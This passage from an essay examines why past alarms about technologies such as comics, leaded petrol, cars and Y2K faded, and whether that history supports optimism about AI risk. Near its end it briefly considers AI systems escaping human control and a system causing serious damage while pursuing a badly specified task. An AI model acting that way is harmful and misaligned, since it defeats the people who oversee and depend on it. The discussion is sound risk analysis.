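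Orben's account fits television better than radio or comics. She says herself that scientists played only a small part in the two earlier alarms, and the comics publishers adopted their code without waiting for research. There was so little evidence in the 1930s that it could hardly have calmed parents. There was more evidence about television, including a large British study that found it did not make children more aggressive, but critics remained unconvinced. Evidence can calm people in other fields, as it partly did with recombinant DNA. But biologists could test whether a particular bacterium infected mice. "Harm to children" is harder to test because it covers many possible effects, most of which also have other causes.

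### Downs and the cost of a solution

In the issue-attention cycle that Downs (1972) describes in *Up and Down with Ecology*, interest falls once people learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. According to the extract at Thingfinder, some people then get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. A newer issue usually arrives at about this point and speeds up the decline. For Orben, the newer technology is the main reason the old worry ends.

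Downs's explanation works well for cars. One of his examples is smog and traffic congestion, which people could reduce only by giving up some of the mobility they enjoy. It works less well for comics, because the remedy required sacrifices from publishers, artists and young readers but none from most parents.

Downs also predicted that organisations created during an alarm would usually outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* tested this with 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, including welfare and transport, this activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The comics code was a private scheme, but it too outlasted the alarm, and the last major publishers abandoned it only in 2011.

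### Whether television drew the worry away

The alarm about comics at first grew as television spread, whereas it should have faded if television was what ended it. About 9% of American homes had a television in 1950, and more than half had one by 1954, when the campaign against comics reached its height. A House subcommittee had already held hearings on violent programmes in 1952. According to Toronto Metropolitan University, early television helped to dramatise Wertham's claims about comics.

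People could evidently worry about several media at once. In a pamphlet for parents, Josette Frank (1949) discussed radio, films and comics together and expected families to learn to use them as they had learned to use books. In a single sentence, the columnist Walter Lippmann blamed films, television and comic books for "purveying violence and lust".

The campaign against comics weakened soon after the publishers adopted the code, which suggests that the code did more than television to end it. Television may have helped stop the campaign from reviving by giving critics of violent entertainment a bigger target.

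The timing fits radio better, but the stories moved to the newer medium along with the attention. During the 1950s, television took over much of radio's drama and its audience, so parents had fewer radio thrillers to worry about. Schramm, Lyle and Parker (1961), in *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, wrote that what television brought to children was "not essentially different" from what radio and films had brought them. The worry about violent stories had followed them to television. Anyone who counts radio and television as two alarms that came to nothing may therefore be counting the same unanswered question about violent stories twice.

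### Whether the code prevented any harm

The comics code would count as adaptation if crime comics were harming children and the code reduced the harm. The code certainly reduced the number of crime comics. If those comics had caused a large share of delinquency, delinquency should have dropped noticeably once they were gone, but Orben points out that adolescent aggression remained a major problem. This makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because children were watching more violence on television in the same years, which could have hidden an improvement.

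The code was a precaution of unknown value, and some of it dealt with things that few people today would consider harmful, such as a possible romance between Batman and Robin. It also hurt the industry financially. Publishers sold about 80 million comics a month in the early 1950s, while the 300 best-selling issues of January 2013 sold fewer than 7 million copies in total. Television and video games surely took many of those readers, so the code can explain only part of the decline.

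The best early evidence on whether such entertainment was harmless comes from television. Schramm and colleagues collected information from 6,000 children and 2,000 parents in ten North American communities, including a Canadian town without television and a similar one that had it. They concluded that most television was probably neither very harmful nor very beneficial for most children, but some of it harmed some children under some conditions. The same may well have been true of radio and comics, although nobody did a comparable study while children were absorbed in them.

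Some of the milder fears were probably correct. Studies since the 1930s have found that frightening stories commonly upset children for a while, and that a few remain seriously disturbed. The Scarsdale mothers were therefore partly right to worry about children's nerves. The evidence that radio or comics turned children into addicts or criminals was always much weaker.

### Faster research on digital harms

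It is also still unclear whether social media causes harm. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that observational studies often find worrying associations, but randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects.

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, *Science*, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether and how such content causes harm.

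According to a University of Cambridge summary, Orben and J. Nathan Matias, of Cornell University, argue that research on digital technology is caught in a cycle. Technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and access to the companies' data. Good evidence about causes therefore arrives late or not at all. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, so the companies have little reason to pay for more research. Some executives have alledgedly demanded evidence of causation before funding safety research, while also refusing to fund research into causation. The makers of leaded petrol similarly demanded proof of harm while controlling most of the research that could have provided it.

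One of their remedies is a public registry where people can report harms from digital products, much as vehicle crash reports help engineers make cars safer. Existing records, such as death records, could also note whether a digital technology was involved. Registries could show researchers where to look, but they would have the same weakness as Wertham's case files, because when nearly everyone uses a product, nearly everyone who comes to harm will have used it. Researchers would still need to compare heavy users with light users, or people who have a particular feature with people who don't.

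Orben and Matias also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. Members of the public, affected communities or a "science court" of experts would set this standard, and would lower it further if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests. Researchers could then test safer designs while still studying the harm. A third proposal copies a practice from chemistry, where an independent body ranks products by their potential for harm so that manufacturers have a reason to develop safer ones.

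A lower standard of evidence will sometimes lead people to act against something harmless. UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology*, which summarises a chapter of the 2026 World Happiness Report, warns that policies could rest on misleading information, but also that harms may continue if governments don't act. The risk of acting wrongly is much smaller when the lower standard is used only to justify a trial. In 1954, for example, some cities could have banned the sale of crime comics to children for a few years while researchers compared juvenile court records there with those in similar cities without a ban. Instead, the publishers changed comics nationwide at once, so researchers had no unaffected cities to use for comparison.

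Researchers need to study a technology early because it becomes harder to change once people depend on it. On the ITIF podcast, Orben suggested collecting data on new products such as virtual reality before anyone is alarmed about them. Preston could not do this for radio, because by 1941 nearly every child she might have studied had grown up with it.

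## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Parents stopped worrying about radio thrillers before anyone knew whether they did lasting harm. In most of the other cases, people eventually learned at least part of the answer, so we can compare when the alarm faded with when the harm declined.

| Case | What people feared | Was it real? | When the alarm fell | When the harm fell | Response | Residual harm |
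|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Brain cancer | Almost certainly not on a large scale | From the mid-1990s, with a partial revival since | No rise to reverse | Exposure limits, weaker handsets, decades of studies | None detected, though a small risk is still possible |
| Recombinant DNA | Escaped bacteria spreading cancer or drug resistance | Probably not, for the standard laboratory strain | Late 1970s to early 1980s | No harm appeared | A seven-month pause, then strict rules that NIH relaxed | No known harm from accidents; deliberate misuse is still possible |
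| Year 2000 problem | Many computers failing at once | The fault was real, but its likely scale is disputed | Within weeks of 1 January 2000 | Before that date, or within months of it | Repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Almost none |
| Motor cars | Deaths, especially of children on foot | Yes | Between 1923 and 1930 | Per mile, from 1909; per person, lastingly only after 1972 | Pedestrians kept to crossings, then safety standards from 1968 | 36,640 US deaths in 2025 |
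| Leaded petrol | Slow poisoning of the public | Yes | By January 1926 | From 1975 in the United States | A committee of experts, then a phase-out 49 years later | Lost intelligence in people already exposed |
| Handheld cameras | Strangers taking and using people's pictures | Yes by the standards of 1890, mostly not by today's | No clear date | Casual snapshots only became more common | Etiquette, and laws on advertisements and intimate images | Depends on the standard |
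| Radio and comic books | Bad nerves, addiction, delinquency | Some children were frightened; the rest is unproven | During the 1950s | Unknown | Little for radio; a publishers' code for comics | Unknown |

### The gap between the two dates

A simple way to compare the cases is to subtract one date from the other:

gap = year the harm began a lasting fall − year the alarm faded

A positive gap means people stopped worrying while the harm continued. For leaded petrol in the United States, the gap is 1975 − 1926 = 49 years.

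For motor cars, the gap between the alarm fading and deaths falling depends on how we count deaths. Deaths per mile were already falling in 1909, about 21 years before the alarm had faded, so by that measure the gap is negative. Deaths per person were slightly higher in 1972 than in 1930, so by that measure the gap is at least 42 years. Total deaths have also fallen since 1972 but are still above their 1930 level. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, or more than 90 a day, even though the rate per mile was close to a record low. Deaths per person seem the best measure, because the original fear was mostly for people on foot. If deaths among children on foot fell sooner than the total, the gap for the original fear would be shorter.

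The gap for the year 2000 problem is close to zero, but this means little. The failures and the end of the worry were both tied to the same date, so they would have come close together whether the repairs were essential or mostly wasted.

We can't calculate a gap for the other four cases. Mobile phones and recombinant DNA have no known harm whose fall we could date. For cameras, people would first have to agree on what counts as harm. For radio and comics, nobody collected the figures. We should not count all of these cases in favour of the optimists. Researchers looked hard for brain tumours from phones and found no sign of a large effect, but they did little to check whether radio caused lasting harm.

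Both long gaps are in cases where someone eventually measured the harm. If Patterson and Needleman had never studied lead, the alarm over leaded petrol would look like a groundless one that a committee of experts had dismissed. Other faded alarms may have similar gaps that no one has found.

### Why the fading itself is weak evidence

A positive gap rules out the explanation that people calmed down because the harm had fallen. Without a date for the harm, we can learn very little from how the alarm faded, because it faded in much the same way whatever the cause, with newspapers losing interest, campaigns ending and people using the technology more.

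How quickly an alarm fades is not a reliable sign of whether it was justified. The alarm over leaded petrol lasted about 15 months and the one over recombinant DNA lasted several years, yet leaded petrol was the harmful one. Reassurance from experts is not a reliable sign either, since experts reassured the public in both cases.

The fading of an alarm would be some evidence of safety if alarms about real dangers usually last longer than alarms about imaginary ones, but we can't tell from the seven cases whether they do. If both kinds are about equally likely to fade, fading should not change our estimate of the danger.

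Alarm can also persist when the measured harm is low. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, discusses nuclear power in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and a United Nations estimate projects about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Air pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, yet people still fear nuclear power more than coal. Parson adds that a low death toll does not prove that people are managing a risk well, particularly when the worst accidents are very rare. A few decades may be too short to show whether they are managing it well.

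### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Four kinds of evidence helped to tell the explanations apart. One was population trends, such as those in cancer registries for phones and death counts for cars. Trends are most informative when people take up a technology quickly and the harm has few other causes. Brain tumours fit that description much better than juvenile delinquency, which rises and falls for many reasons.

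Direct experiments did more to ease fears about recombinant DNA. An experiment can settle whether a particular mechanism works, but it may miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

Comparisons between prepared and unprepared places were most useful for the year 2000 problem, although people still argue about how unprepared Italy really was.

The last kind of evidence was later measurement with better methods, and Needleman's tests of children's teeth are the clearest example. Such evidence can overturn a false reassurance, but it arrives late, and someone has to be willing to fund it after the public has lost interest.

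### How people stop noticing a harm that continues

Two studies suggest that worry does not follow harm closely, which is why this extra evidence is needed. One of them, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019), examined how quickly people get used to unusual weather. It is useful here because it measured people's comments about the weather separately from the weather's effect on their mood.

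The researchers collected 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and identified those about the weather by keyword. They compared each county's temperature in a given week with its average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed or cooled since then and others had hardly changed, so the researchers could test whether people commented less on an unusual temperature after several years of it.

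People did comment less on unusual temperatures as they persisted. In cold weather, a week 3°C colder than the old average prompted extra posts about the weather, but not in places that had been that cold for more than five years in a row. Comments on humid heat dropped off even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

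Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they no longer suffered from them, perhaps having bought warmer coats. They used software to rate the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, long after the remarks had stopped. In the terms used for the seven cases, people had habituated without adapting. The researchers also applied the moving baseline to climate projections for a century of high emissions. About 26% of years would seem cooler than expected, even as the country became much hotter.

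The mood of social media posts is a mild measure of harm, and the researchers compared places rather than following the same people for years. They also studied only average temperatures, and note that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. A similar difference may explain why the refinery deaths of 1924 alarmed the public, while a slow rise in everyone's exposure to lead did not.

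### How people widen their idea of a problem

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a problem becomes rarer in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first of seven experiments, they showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

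The effect appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and even when they asked students to be consistent. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent students weakened the effect but did not stop it.

The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. In one experiment, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As the most threatening faces became rare, the students began to see milder ones as threatening. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

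The participants were small groups of students whose judgements had no real consequences, whereas societies change their standards over decades and partly through argument. The effect may also depend on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in many earlier experiments, mostly searches for a target in a scene, people missed a larger share of targets when these were rare.

The public's level of worry is a poor gauge of how much harm there is. The weather study suggests that people may be calm even though they face as much harm as before, while the experiments with dots and faces suggest that they may still be worried when they face much less.

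Both results could still come from people judging what they see against their recent experience. Suppose worry depends on H − B, where H is the harm now and B is the average harm of recent years. Once the harm has been steady for long enough, B equals H and the worry disappears, whether the harm is 100 deaths a year or 100,000. Levari and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse, and when blue dots became more common, students called fewer borderline dots blue, as we would expect if people get used to a growing problem.

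Habituation alone can't explain every case. In the 1920s, road deaths per person rose too fast for people's expectations to catch up, if those expectations were based on the two-to-eight-year window from the weather study. The alarm faded anyway, so something else must have helped to calm people.

A stricter standard is also not always a mistake. After children's exposure to lead had fallen a long way, researchers found harm at levels far below Kehoe's threshold. The new standard rested on tests of children's intelligence and was more accurate than the old one, although it could look as if people had widened their idea of lead poisoning because serious cases had become rare.

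### When adaptation worked

Adaptation greatly reduced the harm from cars and leaded petrol, and prevented at least some computer failures in 2000. Comparing these cases with the others suggests five conditions that make adaptation easier.

People need to be able to see the harm and tell what caused it. They can do this with a death on the road, but not with a child's slightly lower test score. Parson argues that a new technology is often easy to manage if it does harm in a familiar way, because even a radical invention does not change the laws of chemistry. It is much harder to manage cases where researchers discover a previously unknown way that harm occurs, including harm from a known substance at levels people had thought safe. Leaded petrol is a good example.

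It also helps if many small failures come before any large one. Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, argues that learning from errors is usually better than trying to prevent them all, although society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. That exception matters because people can learn from an error only if they survive it. Cars usually kill one or two people at a time, so engineers had thousands of crashes to study. Early date errors gave programmers years of warning before 2000. Airlines learn from failures that kill nobody, and Parson attributes part of aviation's good safety record to tracking such failures closely.

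People need enough time to act on what they learn. How much time they need depends on how fast the harm grows and how long the remedy takes. Programmers fixing the Y2K bug had a fixed deadline and mostly met it. The phase-out of leaded petrol protected later generations but came too late for most Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s.

Someone must also be able to change the technology. A few manufacturers could redesign nearly every new American car, and NIH could attach conditions to its research grants, but no one could control what millions of camera owners did on the beach. Parson's example is gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200, which leave regulators to either act early or hope for the best. He also thinks broad, loosely defined technologies, including AI, are harder to regulate because one name covers many activities with different risks.

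Finally, mistakes must be recoverable. Fixing the Sheffield hospital program could not undo the wrong results women had already received. Adaptation can stop a harm without making up for the damage already done, so it works best when early losses are small.

These conditions make adaptation possible but do not guarantee it. Cars met most of them by 1930, but federal safety standards came only after a second alarm. Someone also has to want the change enough to overcome the people who benefit from the status quo, which is harder once the public has stopped worrying.

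### Collingridge's dilemma

Two of these conditions, knowing about the harm and being able to change the technology, tend not to hold at the same time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

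The dilemma arises because many effects of a technology appear only after large numbers of people use it, and by then those people have come to depend on it. Companies build factories, workers learn skills, and towns grow around it, so all of them have reasons to resist a change. The car, whose history Collingridge studied, is a good example. A speed limit would have disrupted far fewer lives in 1920 than in 1930, when many more Americans had cars.

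The gaps for leaded petrol and cars were similar in length, but different halves of the dilemma seem to explain them. With lead, the main obstacle was ignorance. Patterson's challenge came in 1965, 39 years after the committee's report, and the first federal limits followed only ten years later. With cars, people knew about the deaths throughout, but they had built their lives and businesses around driving.

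The ignorance about lead was also partly avoidable. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge used the term "Kehoe problem" for a few experts dominating a field of research. Independent studies could have reduced the ignorance much sooner, so the first half of the dilemma was easier to avoid than it seemed.

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that would be easy to correct if they turned out badly, and to keep alternatives available, rather than rely on better predictions. His warning signs that a technology would be hard to correct included long construction times, very large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. By these standards, a country that relies on many small power stations can correct a mistake more easily than one that relies on a few enormous ones, although it may give up some economies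 of scale. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. The Cincinnati vote on speed governors shows why this gap is serious, since the children most at risk from fast cars could not vote.

Parson argues that history refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, in which nobody could ever control a harmful technology, because rich countries have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution. Regulation usually came late but caught up. Parson counts this as success only if the environment does not suffer sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

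Recombinant DNA came closest to avoiding the dilemma. Biologists paused without waiting for an accident to reveal the risks, and because few laboratories used the technique yet, the pause disrupted relatively little work. Parson recommends that rules made under deep uncertainty should be easy to tighten or loosen as people learn more, and the NIH guidelines worked roughly this way. He acknowledges that the biologists may have been lucky, although the uneventful years after the 1981 exemption make that less likely for the standard laboratory strain.

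## Which explanation the optimist argument needs

The alarm about recombinant DNA faded, and the standard laboratory strain was probably harmless all along. The alarm about leaded petrol also faded, while the fuel went on poisoning children. Someone who cites faded alarms as a reason to be calm about AI needs most of them to resemble the first case. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Earlier technologies caused alarm.
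2. The alarms faded.
3. They faded because the feared harm was never coming.
4. AI belongs with these technologies.
5. So the feared harm from AI is not coming either.

Historians can easily document the first two premises. People who make the argument often leave the third, the harmlessness explanation, unstated. They could weaken it slightly without hurting the argument. Mobile phones are a good example for an optimist because no large rise in tumours followed, even though people stopped worrying before the evidence came in. Once researchers have established whether the harm came, the fading of the alarm adds almost no evidence.

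The fourth premise is harder to defend than it looks, because each harmless technology is harmless for its own reasons. The photons phones emit carry too little energy to break chemical bonds. K-12 bacteria are safe partly because they rarely colonise the human gut. Neither reason applies to AI. A reason that did apply would probably have to be about people, such as a tendency to exaggerate the danger of anything new. Slovic's research gives this idea some support, since unfamiliarity was one of the two main factors in how people rated hazards. But this tendency would only make alarm poor evidence of danger, and AI could still be dangerous.

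### The argument under the other explanations

The table shows what happens to the argument when another explanation replaces the third premise.

| Explanation | New third premise | What follows if AI is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The feared harm was never coming | The feared harm is not coming |
| Adaptation | People prevented or reduced the harm | Things will go well if people respond well enough and in time |
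| Habituation | The harm continued and people stopped objecting | People will stop objecting while the harm continues |
| Attention shift | People started worrying about something newer | People will worry about something else, whether or not AI is dangerous |

Adaptation still gives grounds for hope, but the forecast holds only if people adapt again. Similarly, a patient who hears that people with their infection nearly always recover when they take antibiotics has good reason to be hopeful, but still needs to take the antibiotics.

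When alarm fades because people get used to a harm, the fading is no evidence of safety. If AI belonged with such cases, we should expect lasting harm. The same holds if AI is like leaded petrol, where people were falsely reassured. When alarm fades because people shift their attention to something else, the danger is as uncertain as it was at the start.

### How much a faded alarm should change our minds

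Past alarms faded for a mixture of reasons. Fading still makes it more likely that a technology was harmless, as an optimist might reply, but probably not by much. Suppose we know only that a past technology caused alarm. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates from historical data.

| Possibility | Probability at first | Chance that the alarm fades | Probability after learning that it faded |
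|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 95% | 53.7% |
| Harmful, but people fixed it | 30% | 90% | 30.5% |
| Harmful, and people tolerated it | 20% | 70% | 15.8% |

To get the last column, we multiply the first two figures in each row and divide by the total for all three rows. For harmlessness:

(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.475 ÷ 0.885 ≈ 0.537

Learning that the alarm faded therefore raises the probability that the technology was harmless only from 50% to about 54%, because the alarm would probably have faded in any case. Even if people never stopped objecting to a harm that continued, so that the 70% became zero, the probability would rise only to about 64%, because adaptation would still be a likely explanation.

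Learning that a country had taken no precautions and come to no harm would be much stronger evidence. If that outcome had a 95% chance with a harmless technology and a 20% chance with either kind of harmful one, it would raise the probability that the technology was harmless from 50% to about 83%.

A long list of faded alarms does not easily solve this problem. With these figures, we should expect about 54 of 100 faded alarms to have concerned something harmless, compared with 50 before we knew they had faded. A complete record in which every alarm faded would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that the true share of harmless technologies was higher than 50%. But people who compile lists of faded alarms leave out the ones that never faded, so their lists would look much the same whatever the share was.

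### What optimists can say for harmlessness

The best-known optimists support their case with more than history. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) also argues directly that AI is harmless. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". He calls the fear that AI will decide to destroy humanity a "category error".

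This is the right kind of argument because it gives a reason specific to AI, as the photon calculation did for phones, but the reason is much weaker. A chess program is not alive and has no desires, yet it chooses moves that defeat its opponent. Developers now train AI systems to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and such a system could do serious damage while pursuing a badly specified task, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, also notices that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate when listing its benefits but as mere code when discussing its dangers.

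Andreessen asks people who fear extinction what testable hypothesis they are offering and what would falsify it. That is a fair demand, and biologists met a similar one in the 1970s by building the kind of organism they feared and feeding it to mice. People who say that AI cannot have dangerous goals should also propose a test that their claim could fail.

According to algon33 in *The doomers were right*, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. The comparison is weak because coffee houses did contribute to revolutions. LeCun made a better historical argument in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He likened restricting access to AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and called this "medieval obscurantism".

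That comparison is a good reminder that restrictions can deprive people of a great deal of knowledge. It does not show that AI is harmless, and printing is a doubtful example of a harmless technology. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 essay, points out that religious division, war and propaganda came before most of the benefits of mass literacy.

LeCun's technical argument does not depend on history. He said that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, and that they can invent new things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He expects human-level AI to take much longer than two or three years. If he is right, people have more time to prepare, which supports the forecast that they will adapt to AI rather than the forecast that it will be harmless. In the same speech, he warned that it would be very dangerous for culture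 and democracy if a handful of companies' systems controlled the information people receive.

In May, Fortune (2026) quoted LeCun as calling the warnings about AI "extremely destructive", because some high-school students had become depressed after reading that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Needless alarm hurts people, so anyone deciding whether to issue a warning should consider that harm. But the students' distress is not evidence about whether the warnings are true.

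### Whether the base rate is informative

A more cautious version of the argument treats history as a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, apply this version to a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. In the model, AI gives people such good answers that they make less effort to work things out themselves. They then contribute less to shared knowledge, which collapses under some conditions.

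Kallel and El Louadi reply partly by pointing to history. Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and later critics had similar fears about printing, the telephone and the internet. The two accept that this does not prove the alarm about AI false, since AI may be different in kind. Earlier tools mostly stored or spread the results of people's reasoning, while AI can do some of the reasoning for them. But Kallel and El Louadi think the long run of failed predictions should still lower our estimate of the danger.

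This is reasonable for fears about memory and thinking, if the failed predictions are a fair sample. It helps much less with other fears about AI, since a good record with writing and calculators is little evidence about whether someone will use AI to build a biological weapon. Kallel and El Louadi also credit "adaptive institutional and individual responses" with proving the earlier predictions wrong. Their base rate therefore reflects how often people coped with a technology, and it is a reason to expect less danger from AI only if people respond as well as they did before.

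Other reference classes give gloomier base rates. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* compares AI with the largest technological changes rather than individual inventions. By its account, farming worsened people's health for about 10,000 years, and the harmful phase of industrialisation lasted closer to 100 years. It also finds exceptions, such as vaccines and modern sanitation, which helped people almost immediately. The sample is very small, and the writer admits to widening it by asking ChatGPT a leading question. But for anyone who expects AI to transform the economy as thoroughly as steam power did, steam power is probably a better comparison than the bicycle.

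### Where Alexander is right and where he is too quick

Scott Alexander gave the best-known answer to the coffee argument in a 2024 essay. After recalling fears that came true, he considers a more charitable reading, that the coffee story may be meant to show that alarms can be wrong. If so, it refutes only someone who is certain of disaster, and few people are. Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. For example, the AI researcher Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that anyone will build a superintelligent machine.

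Alexander is too quick when he requires optimists to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored. The optimist is asking how often an alarm turns out to be right, and a danger that nobody raised an alarm about is not one of the cases to count. Imagine 100 technologies:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused alarm | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Caused no alarm | 9 | 81 | 90 |

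In this invented example, 70% of alarms are false, even though the nine neglected dangers outnumber the seven false alarms. The optimist would be right that a typical alarm is mistaken. But 30% of the technologies that caused alarm would be harmful, compared with 10% of those that did not, so alarms can be a good reason to investigate even when most of them are false.

Some of Alexander's neglected dangers also belong in the top row. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, and cities banned it in 1924, so it counts as a case where the alarm was right.

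Alexander also doubts that a past worry would tell us much even if it were chosen at random, because we have so much other evidence about whether things are dangerous. We do have that evidence for coffee, which millions of people have drunk for centuries. With AI, experts disagree about what the direct evidence shows, and base rates are most useful when direct evidence is weak. But Alexander's criticism of handpicked examples still stands, and nobody has compiled an unbiased list of past alarms.

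### Whether an optimist can dismiss the alarm

Optimists who rely on adaptation face another difficulty, because alarm helped cause much of it. The scientists whose letter raised the alarm about recombinant DNA also asked for the tests that later calmed it. Nader's book helped bring about the car safety laws of 1966, and warnings about the year 2000 computer bug persuaded companies to pay for repairs. Telling people not to worry because they always adapt could therefore make them less likely to adapt.

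This objection has limits. Deaths per mile on American roads fell by two-thirds between 1930 and 1961, when there was little public alarm. Protecting catalytic converters was a major reason for the first limits on lead in petrol. An optimist can also attack an exaggerated warning or a badly designed law without dismissing every concern. But an optimist can't consistently cite the success of past precautions as proof that the people who called for them were foolish.

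Thierer's answer is that people solve problems mostly by trial and error after they appear. He thinks acting on worst-case fears beforehand would also prevent many of the best outcomes. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a similar case about law. Courts already have general rules on fraud, injury and contracts, which they can apply to AI as they applied them to earlier inventions. Lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and large companies may shape the new rules to keep out competitors. Agencies then find outdated rules hard to change. Dickinson concludes that legal changes should be "rare, modest, and general".

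The history of the camera partly supports this view. Georgia's judges recognised a right to privacy without waiting for a statute, but New Yorkers got protection only when the legislature acted. General law also works only when injured people can show what injured them, which the families of children harmed by leaded petrol could not have done.

Thierer's own description of trial and error includes people who push back against new technologies. He mentions the stigma attached to wearing Google Glass and how public shaming can make companies change course. Such complaints are alarm on a small scale, so he comes close to conceding the objection. If people had taken advice not to worry, they would have complained less, and trial and error would have worked more slowly.

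### Whether AI meets the conditions for adaptation

People adapt most easily when they can see a harm and its cause, they have enough time to respond, small failures come before large ones, someone can change the technology, and mistakes are recoverable. Whether AI meets these conditions depends on which harm people fear.

Many everyday harms from AI meet most of these conditions. If a chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds, some of them will notice and complain. The company can correct the chatbot and pay the customers back. Optimists have good reason to expect people to deal with problems like this.

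Slower harms may be much harder to see. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be sharing less of what they know, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats that researchers cannot read. If shared knowledge were declining, proving it might take years, and by then people might depend on AI too much to change their habits easily.

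Attacks that use AI, and AI systems that escape human control, raise different problems. Small incidents may come first and teach developers a lot. But a criminal group might need only one capable model and one success, so the first incident of a particular kind could also be the worst. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can see what is happening inside it. If developers cannot see this well enough, they may miss the early warnings they need in order to adapt.

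A few companies build the most powerful models, so they could change the technology quickly, as car manufacturers could. But a company that held back alone would lose ground to its rivals. Openly released models are harder to control, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. LeCun supports Project Tapestry, an effort to let many countries train a shared open model. The project would reduce the concentration of power that worries him, but nobody could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

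Some of the feared mistakes, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, could not be undone. A good record so far is weak reassurance about disasters of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The other 82% of the time, no disaster would occur, and many people would conclude that there had never been any danger.

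### Whether there will be time

How long people will have to adapt is the most disputed of these conditions. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's largest effects will take decades to arrive. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Laboratories may improve their methods quickly, but a hospital or bank has to reorganise its work, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on AI. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

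Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to find problems and correct them. They favor making society more resilient, meaning better able to limit damage and recover from it, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In a later guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Their argument is much better than a list of faded alarms because it gives a reason why adaptation should work for AI.

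*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison with earlier technological revolutions but notes that they hurt many of the people who lived through them. Its writer offers two-to-one odds that, even if superintelligent AI has led to a reasonably good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for a time.

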